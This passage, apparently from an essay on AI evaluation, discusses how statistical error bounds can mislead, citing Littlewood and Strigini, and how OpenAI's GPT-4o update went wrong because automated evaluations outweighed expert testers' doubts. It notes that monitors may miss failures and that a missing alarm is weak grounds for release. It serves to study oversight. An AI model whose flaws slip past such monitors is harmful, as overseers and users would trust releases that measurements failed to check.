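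Without such an argument, a bound can mislead. Littlewood and Strigini warned that some safety requirements are far stricter than anything testing can demonstrate. A developer who has shown that fewer than 1% of answers are wrong has shown almost nothing about a disaster that must happen less than once in a billion answers. A manager who sees a green light on a dashboard may not notice the difference between meeting the error bound and ruling out the disaster.

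Developers can also give numbers more weight than better evidence that is harder to measure. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake with GPT-4o was trusting automated evaluations and user trials over the expert testers. OpenAI largely agreed, saying it should have paid closer attention to the testers, whose doubts had pointed to something its other measurements missed.

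Much of this disagreement is about how developers use the results. A developer who stops when an alarm goes off can limit the damage even if the monitor misses many failures. It is much riskier to release a model because no alarm went off, since the monitor may not measure what has gone wrong. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over testers' concerns even when its measurements look good.
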